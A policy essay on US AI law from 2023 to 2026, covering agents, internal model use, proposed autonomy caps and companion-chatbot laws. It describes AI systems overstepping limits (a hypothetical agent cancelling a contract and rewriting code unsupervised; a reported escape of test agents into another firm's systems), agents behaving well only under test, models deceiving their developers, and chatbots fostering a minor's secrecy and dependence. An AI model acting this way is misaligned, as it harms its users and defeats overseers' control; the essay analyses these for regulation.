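Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI agent to cut costs by 10%. Over a weekend, the agent cancels a timber supplier's contract, opens accounts with a cheaper supplier and a payment service, and changes the ordering system's code to send new orders to the cheaper supplier. It does all this without publishing anything. By Monday, the old supplier has sold the timber to someone else, and the new one can't deliver for two months.

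The agent's actions cause the furniture maker's losses. The email cancelling the contract is almost the only output an outsider would see, and labeling it would not recover the lost timber.

### Three bills and a cancelled contract

The AI Labeling Act of 2023, Colorado's SB 24-205 and California's SB 1047 were among the broadest bills of their time on AI content, decisions and models, respectively, but together they would have required very little in this case.

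| What the agent does | AI Labeling Act | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the supplier | Probably a notice that AI wrote the email | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cancels the contract | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Opens two accounts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Changes the ordering code | Possibly a notice, if code counts as text | Nothing | Nothing |

The Colorado law covered decisions about individual people, so it would not have applied when the agent stopped buying from the timber supplier, which is a business. If the agent had instead saved the money by dismissing a bookkeeper in Denver, the law's rules on notice, reasons and appeals would have applied. The duties depended on whom the decision harmed, regardless of how independently the agent had acted.

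Under SB 1047, the developer of the underlying model might have tested it thoroughly for catastrophic abilities and found none, but the furniture maker would still have had no duty to supervise what the model did with the company's passwords.

None of the three measures would have required human approval of the cancellation, a record of the agent's steps, or a limit on its spending. Utah's SB 149 prevents a business from blaming generative AI, but only in consumer protection claims, and the supplier is not a consumer.

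### A model that only its developer uses

In the second case, a developer trains a very large model and lets only its own staff use it. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps design its successor.

OpenAI appears to have been using an unreleased model internally when legislators first tried ChatGPT. It has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said its staff had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, so anyone who read the announcement could have learned that companies use their models before the public does.

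Read literally, the AI Labeling Act might have required a notice on text that only the developer's engineers would read. California's SB 942 would not have applied, because it covers only publicly accessible systems. The Colorado law would have applied only if the developer used the model for something like choosing whom to hire.

SB 1047 would have covered a model used only inside the company that developed it. Before using the model for anything other than training or evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. President Biden's executive order required reports on the largest training runs, whether or not the company released the model.

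The gap for internal use was therefore narrower than the gap for agents. Unlike most rules about content or consumers, rules about training cover models that no one outside the company has seen. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked the executive order, so little of this protection remained by early 2025.

### Early agents and early warnings

Researchers published a detailed warning about agents within three months of ChatGPT's release. In February 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identified four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination. The furniture maker's system has all of them:

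- Underspecification: the company says what it wants but not how to get it.
- Directness of impact: nobody stands between the system and the supplier.
- Goal-directedness: the system works towards a measurable target, a tenth off costs.
- Long-term planning: the system opens the new account because a later step needs it.

Chan and colleagues wrote about harms they expected. They noted that systems able to make open-ended decisions over long periods without human intervention had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". Their example of a more agentic tool was WebGPT, an OpenAI research system that could look through web pages to answer a question. They said it could compile a literature review only "to some extent".

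Other warnings followed while legislators were still drafting. Gary Marcus described Auto-GPT to senators in May 2023. That December, OpenAI published a paper on governing agents that discussed human approval for important actions, records of what agents do, and reliable ways to stop them. By the start of the 2024 sessions, a drafter could have found the main ideas for governing them.

The same drafter would also have found that agents failed at most of the tasks researchers set them. *WebArena*, from July 2023, tested agents on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other web services. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed about 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 78 per cent for people, so the furniture maker's agent would probably have got stuck on the supplier's website. *SWE-bench*, from October 2023, tested models on real problems from software projects, and the best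 model solved about 2 per cent.

Agents then improved quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its latest model solved 49 per cent of a checked subset of *SWE-bench* problems. It also released a trial version of a tool that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. By then, nearly all 2024 state legislative sessions had ended. Legislators had been warned in time but had seen little to make the warnings feel urgent.

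### Whether the chat window explains the gap

The chatbot interface is a poor explanation for the neglect of internal use. Outsiders can't see what a company does with its own model, and they would have seen no more if OpenAI had released its technology as a voice assistant or a tool for programmers. In addition, SB 1047 covered internal use in 2024, even though chatbots were by far the most familiar kind of AI at the time.

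The explanation is more plausible for agents. One small sign is an Illinois bill, HB 3021, listed as introduced in a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026). It would require businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a "chatbot or AI agent" that they might mistake for a human representative. In this bill, an agent is something a person talks to, much like a chatbot. But a bill about deceiving customers would naturally focus on conversation, whatever its sponsor thought agents could do.

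Legislators responded faster to ChatGPT than to AI agents, which suggests that the chatbot interface shaped what they tried to regulate. Senator Finegold filed his bill seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, in January 2025, but Senator Mark Warner of Virginia didn't publish a draft bill on consumer agents until June 2026, about 17 months later. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI. State legislators were also slow. After the 2025 sessions, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* described agentic AI as a topic only "starting to emerge".

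The difference suggests that a product millions of people can try gets a much faster response. The chat window may not be the reason, though, since ChatGPT was free and Operator at first cost $200 a month. Early agents also performed poorly, which by itself explains most of the legislative silence about them in 2023 and 2024. At most, ChatGPT probably made it a little easier for legislators to put off thinking about agents.

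### Law that already applied to agents

Legislators also had a good reason to wait, because older law already addressed some of what an agent might do. Federal law's broad definitions of AI covered agents, and contract law had recognised automated agents for more than twenty years.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew the terms. The act's official comments anticipated AI that would act autonomously as well as automatically, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to cover it. Under a federal law from 2000, a contract is likewise not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided the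 agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

The furniture maker would therefore probably be bound by the accounts its agent opened. If its contract with the timber supplier didn't allow the cancellation, the supplier could sue for breach without having to prove that anyone at the furniture company intended it. A customer who lost money because of the changed code might have a negligence claim if the company had given the agent its passwords without any checks. Chan and colleagues compare this liability to that of an employer who carelessly hires someone who then causes harm.

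Existing law becomes less reliable when liability depends on a person's intent. Suppose the agent had guessed a password and cancelled the contract from inside the supplier's computer system. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission, and nobody at the furniture maker intended a break-in. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that it was hard to hold anyone responsible under current law for what agents do, particularly for computer crimes without human intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise suggests that existing law may offer no clear answer.

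Liability for ordinary mistakes can also be unclear. The law firm DWT (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user did authorise a booking. Rules on unauthorised payments and on undoing contracts offer partial analogies, but they don't clearly determine whether the user, the hotel or the agent's provider should bear the cost.

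Contract and negligence law also apply mainly after the damage is done, and they depend on evidence. If the furniture maker's agent kept no record of its steps, the supplier could still prove the cancellation, but a customer might never be able to prove what went wrong in the code. A duty to keep a log would have been useful even where liability was already clear.

The case for waiting is fairly strong for 2023 and weaker for late 2024. A law written in 2023 might have been designed around Auto-GPT and quickly become obsolete. Even in 2026, Goodman thinks Warner's draft would require things nobody can yet provide, such as a reliable account of why an agent did something. She adds that the draft could still work if government can push the technology forward, for example by supporting standards for independent audits. Legislators in 2024 could have funded such work without deciding in detail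 what agents might do.

### A cap on autonomous steps

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating advanced agents by how long they can act on their own. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He argues that a threshold based on training, like the one in SB 1047, misses much of what makes agents capable. An agent can also gain ability from computation it does while running, for instance by searching through many plans before choosing one.

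Regulators could try to limit that computation instead, but Osogami sees practical problems. The amount needed for a given result varies greatly between models, several copies of an agent can work in parallel, and an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. An agent that keeps learning also makes it harder to distinguish training from use.

Osogami instead proposes counting an agent's actions. He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries a low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In the simplest version of the rule, regulators treat sequences of T actions as acceptable, and allow them, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If long experience showed that sequences of 20 actions were strongly acceptable, an agent could take 21. Regulators would need evidence about sequences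 of 21 before they allowed 22.

The rule ignores the state of the world in which the agent starts. Osogami accepts that an action's danger often depends on its circumstances, but nobody can observe all the relevant ones in an open-ended environment, whereas the agent's own actions are easy to record. He also assumes that developers can remove individually dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from the agent's options, so the cap is for harm from combinations of individually harmless steps.

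Under one version of the scheme, developers or deployers would give a regulator a description of the permitted actions, the maximum number of steps before a person must intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could exclude internal reasoning and cover only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software. At the limit, the agent would shut down or consult a person.

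If the furniture maker's agent were limited to three outside actions, it could cancel the contract and open both accounts but would have to stop before changing the code. Somebody might then discover the problem on Saturday instead of Monday. The contract would still be gone, because cancelling it counts as one action, the same as looking up a price. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk. A cap designed to prevent extinction, rather than the loss of a timber contract, would probably allow the agent far more than three actions.

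Developers could also get around the count. An agent might write one program that does all four jobs and then run it as a single action. Osogami would have regulators review how each developer defines an action, but the developer would know its system much better than the regulators would. He also says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to verify that each is safe. That standard would probably exclude the furniture maker's agent and most general coding agents, because "change the code" could mean almost anything.

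A more serious problem is that the trials may provide weak evidence of safety. Osogami warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well until its developer deploys it, or even until a particular date. Such an agent could also behave perfectly through every 20-step trial, so a clean record would be little evidence of how it would behave at step 21. Very rare disasters would be hard to detect in short trials even if the agent hid nothing.

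When agents work together, he would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents whose efforts combine without coordination. Federal documents rarely mention risks from interacting systems.

The proposal will slow the growth of autonomous abilities, as Osogami says he intends. Its strict form seems impractical for most commercial software. The requirement to declare what an agent may do and when a person must step in would be easier to adopt. It would also have required the furniture maker to consider its passwords before the weekend.

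### What California and New York added

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

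The developer in the second case would therefore have to plan for and report on the risks of its private model, even if it never released the model. The law mostly leaves the developer to decide what precautions are adequate. The idea was already in SB 1047, so the law more likely fills a gap left by that bill's veto than reflects a new concern among legislators about internal use.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and would not cover the furniture maker's lost contract. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it materially increases catastrophic risk.

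New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, closely follows California's law, including on internal use. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. AB 316 covers far more than Utah's rule on consumer protection claims, so the furniture maker could not escape a customer's lawsuit by saying that the agent had acted alone. The law may have clarified more than it changed, because courts had not generally accepted software as an excuse.

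In 2026 California went further for employees when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947 (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). The act prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output and must then notify the employee. If the furniture maker's bookkeeper worked in Sacramento, the agent could still cancel the timber order but could no longer dismiss the bookkeeper by itself.

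### The agent bills of 2026

Warner published his draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as the AI AGENT Act, S.5051, on 21 July. The same day, according to DWT, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into another AI company's systems. The incident involved both an autonomous system and a model that its developer had not yet released. Several more bills soon followed.

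| Bill | Main requirement | Would it affect the furniture maker? |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Consumers' agents must be loyal, keep records and register | Probably not; it concerns consumers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their models | Only through the underlying model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | National standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents | Perhaps, if it adopted the standards |
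| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for operators and developers when agents hack | Only if the agent hacked someone |

Warner's bill would let people choose an agent to shop or manage their accounts on online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. The agent would have to follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records of its actions. These duties govern actions, and the 2023 and 2024 bills imposed almost nothing like them on ordinary software. But DWT points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent does something the user never authorised.

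Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's report. "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," Lieu said, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). His statement is close to the hypothesis, but he was describing a change in the technology. He had also sponsored the bill on autonomous nuclear launches in 2023, so chatbots had not kept him from thinking about machines that act. The new bill would also require developers to report incidents, and would let senior federal officials order a company to slow or shut down a system they judged capable of catastrophic harm.

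Through the Stop Rogue AI Act, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler seek standards for agents inside both government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, links the proposal to the July break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill deals with the problem of intent that Ohm described. As 葉 explains, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover operators who know their agents will recklessly cause hacking damage. It would also cover developers who fail to take reasonable precautions when they know, or should know, that their agents can hack. Both could face criminal charges and lawsuits.

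When Hawley listed AI's dangers at the May 2023 hearing, he left out systems that act on their own. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a hearing almost entirely about such systems. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes it as covering both cyberattacks by agents and developers' liability. ChatGPT still had a chat window, but by then agents worked, and some had caused trouble.

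Warner's draft came before OpenAI's report, so the incident can't explain all of the new interest. By the time of the draft, agents had become products that could book trips and buy things, so a senator concerned with competition and consumer protection could approach them through familiar issues. In both cases, legislators responded to something agents had begun to do, as they had responded to ChatGPT in 2023.

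None of the four bills appears to have become law. Judging by their published descriptions, none would require the furniture maker to have a person approve a contract cancellation.

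## The effects of the conversation itself

Few bills from 2023 and 2024 dealt with what can happen to someone who talks to a chatbot for months, such as emotional dependence or bad advice in a crisis. Legislators had good reason to ignore agents, which barely worked in 2023, but chatbots did work and some legislators were using them. The omission is hard to explain if the chatbot interface shaped the bills, because conversation is the interface's most distinctive feature.

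### What the early bills left out

The Future of Privacy Forum's list of enacted laws has no chatbot laws from 2023 or 2024 and five from 2025. Senator Schatz's labelling bill mentioned chatbots in 2023, so the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that chatbots "began attracting legislative attention in 2025". But his bill was about labels, and Utah's SB 149, like California's 2018 bot law, was about disclosure. The Kids Online Safety Act might have reached further before senators narrowed it in July 2023.

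The available lists can't prove that nobody tried to regulate emotional dependence. Lenhart's list of federal bills stops in October 2023, and a list of enacted laws leaves out bills that failed, so a failed state bill on the subject may well exist.

Lawmakers had heard that conversations with chatbots could go wrong. In February 2023 the *New York Times* ran a front-page conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had told Roose that it loved him. Lenhart recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) that she had seen technology journalism capture lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". The story helped draw Congress to AI, but the content bills that followed would have done almost nothing about a chatbot that behaved this way.

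### The AI Shield for Kids Act

Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced the main early exception on 16 May 2023, the day Sam Altman testified to the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *AI Shield for Kids Act* (2023), S.1626, would have given the Federal Communications Commission 180 days to write rules for products used by people under 18. Companies would have needed consent from a parent or guardian to offer a minor any AI feature, "including an artificial intelligence chat feature". Parents could have withdrawn consent at any time, and the company could not have charged them for removing the feature.

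The ban on fees was a response to Snapchat. According to the Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces the ASK Act to Protect Kids from AI* (2023), Snapchat had recently required users to have a paid subscription before they could remove its AI features. Scott said he was "terrified by the lack of control available to parents" over social media and AI.

The bill used the broad 2018 definition of AI from the defence authorisation act, so it might also have required a parent's permission for a spam filter or a feed of recommended videos. But it regulated only access to chatbots, not what they could tell a child once a parent had agreed. The bill lapsed at the end of the 118th Congress.

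### Telling users it is a machine, and changing what it does

Suppose a 14-year-old talks for two hours every night to a chatbot that plays her best friend. She writes that she would rather talk to it than to anyone at school. The chatbot replies that the others don't understand her the way it does, and that her parents don't need to know about their talks.

A disclosure duty requires the company to tell the user that they are talking to a machine. The user probably knows this already, and the company can comply by adding a banner without changing anything the chatbot writes. A conduct duty requires the company to prevent the chatbot from doing certain things, such as encouraging secrecy or dependence. To comply, the company might have to retrain the model, filter its replies, or test how it behaves over hundreds of messages.

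Disclosure duties are much easier to enforce than rules against manipulation, because an investigator can see whether the required banner appeared. Deciding whether a reply was manipulative takes judgement and may depend on everything the user and the chatbot wrote before it.

Many chatbot laws also require a crisis protocol, a set procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. The protocol governs the chatbot's behaviour only after such a mention. The girl in the example hasn't mentioned either, so it would not yet apply to her.

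### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over her teenage son's death by suicide. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, she alleged that his mental health problems and death resulted from his interactions with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate in September 2025 and criticised features such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

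Another case shows how long such harm can stay hidden. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she began using chatbots and died by suicide within a year. She died in November 2023, during the 118th Congress, but her family did not sue until September 2025. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle both cases, according to *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (Intelligibberish, 2026).

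By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum had counted 13 such lawsuits, most brought by parents. State governments also sued. Kentucky's attorney general relied on data privacy and deceptive practices laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states accused OpenAI in October 2026 of hurting children and deceiving adults. These suits rest on general consumer law, so chatbots, like agents, were already subject to some regulation before legislators wrote rules for them.

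Much of the content of the new bills, as well as their urgency, seems to have come from the lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the 2026 bills closely mirrored the plaintiffs' complaints about human-like design, features that prolong use, and missing parental controls.

### New York and California in 2025

New York acted first, in May 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by combining memory of earlier sessions, "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and ongoing dialogue about personal matters. New York's definition depends partly on what the chatbot says unprompted, whereas Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had defined generative AI in 2023 by its ability to respond to a person's prompts.

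The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

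*California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), signed that October, has a wider definition than New York's law. It covers a system with a natural language interface that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which New York's law might exempt as a product designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency.

Under SB 243 an operator must:

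- say that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- keep and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services;
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

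From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier, stronger version of SB 243 would have addressed rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals, as in slot machines, and efforts to encourage heavier use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators dropped both provisions, and the duties that remained were mostly the easier ones to check. According to a later analysis, legislators also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted some smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

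### The laws of 2026

The November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from 98 bills in 34 states in March. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in late August, 11 of them from 2026. California and New York have since passed more, bringing the 2026 total to at least 13.

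Most of these are companion laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve states as they stood in September, including the two from 2025. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features designed to maximise use. Nine take effect only in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of whether the requirements work.

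The states differ more on conduct than on disclosure. Connecticut forbids a company to offer a minor a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot should respond to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds mostly small variations on the three-hour interval for reminders, with hourly notices for minors in Connecticut and Washington.

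In September 2026 California restored some of what it had cut from SB 243. According to Levy, chatbot developers must now assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks and undergo an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions. In March the Future of Privacy Forum had found no bill that would set such limits.

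New York went further on conduct with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. It bars companion chatbots from twelve kinds of "unsafe" behaviour towards minors. They may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that they are real people with emotions or that they have an actual relationship with the child. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

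### Proposals in Congress

Hawley, Blumenthal and 18 other senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had still not voted on it that June. The committee's version would make companies freeze existing AI companion accounts until they had verified that each user was an adult (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). It would also ban AI companions for minors (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

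The bill also covers ordinary consumer chatbots. They would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and they could not claim to be licensed professionals. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offence for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves or engages them in sexually explicit conduct.

The House passed a milder measure as part of the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117. However, Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that key senators gave the package little chance in that form. The package's chatbot provisions, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them, resemble the common state rules, including a break after three hours of uninterrupted use.

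A third proposal, the CHATBOT Act, revives Scott's idea of parental consent in more detail. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, children under 13 would need a family account that lets parents limit time, switch off rewards and block purchases. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account.

The 14-year-old's nightly talks would fare very differently under these measures, assuming that the company knows her age.

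| Measure | What would change for her |
|---|---|
| AI Shield for Kids Act, 2023 | She would need a parent's consent, and nothing else would change |
| New York's companion law, 2025 | A daily notice; a crisis referral if she mentioned self-harm |
| California SB 243, 2025 | A notice; a crisis referral; some limits on sexual content |
| GUARD Act, committee version, 2026 | She could not use the companion |
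| New York's October 2026 law | The chatbot could not claim a real friendship or encourage secrecy |

She would never see California's reminder to take a break, because she stops after two hours.

### Free speech and privacy

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims because they targeted speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. But she accepted that users have a right to receive that output and that the company could assert that right for them, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Because of the settlement, a higher court is unlikely to decide the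 question in this case.

New laws face the same objection. The trade association NetChoice says the KIDS Act "treats legal speech as inherently harmful to children". The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the test a court applies depends on the kind of rule. A requirement to state plain facts about a commercial product may get lenient review. A rule about a design feature may get no special scrutiny if it doesn't restrict speech, but a rule that singles out particular content can face the strictest test.

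By that reasoning, requiring a notice that the chatbot is a machine is fairly safe, but New York's ban on flattery is much less so, because a court would have to read the messages to apply it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". To prepare for strict scrutiny, the GUARD Act declares that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest". That may not be enough, since a compelling interest did not save California's election deepfake law.

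The main privacy objection concerns age checks, since a company can't identify minors reliably without also checking adults. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the bill combines the worst features of existing age-verification schemes with a ban that leaves parents no say. The committee responded to part of this concern by requiring accounts and age checks only for companions, rather than for nearly every chatbot as in the original bill. Both versions limit how long companies can keep the data and forbid sharing it. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the data afterwards.

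Crisis protocols raise a privacy problem, because a company can detect suicidal thoughts only by scanning private conversations for them. California bars companies from including users' names and personal details in their reports to the state, but companies still scan the conversations.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends transparency, parental tools and safeguards against documented harms instead of age checks and bans. Parental tools would intrude less on adults, but they would do little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot, and the girl's companion encourages that secrecy.

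### The same senators, a different regulated object

Several sponsors of the new federal bills had also worked on AI in 2023. Their bills then treated the chatbot as a source of content, but by 2026 they were treating it as something users form relationships with. Hawley and Blumenthal went from a bill about legal immunity for generated content to one that defines a companion by its displays of affection or its persistent persona. Pete Ricketts, whose 2023 bill would have required watermarks, co-sponsors the GUARD Act. Brian Schatz moved from labelling a chatbot's replies to letting parents limit how long a child talks to it.

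The chat window alone can't have determined whether lawmakers regulated a chatbot's output or the effects of talking to it, because people still typed messages and read replies in 2026. But the way legislators tried the interface may have mattered. A senator who asks for a speech or a tweet sees the text within seconds, while dependence develops in private over weeks. Brief trials of ChatGPT could therefore have encouraged bills about content, even though the product was built for conversation. There is also a simpler explanation, that legislators acted on the effects of conversation once bereaved parents came forward, and the record isn't enough to tell the two apart.
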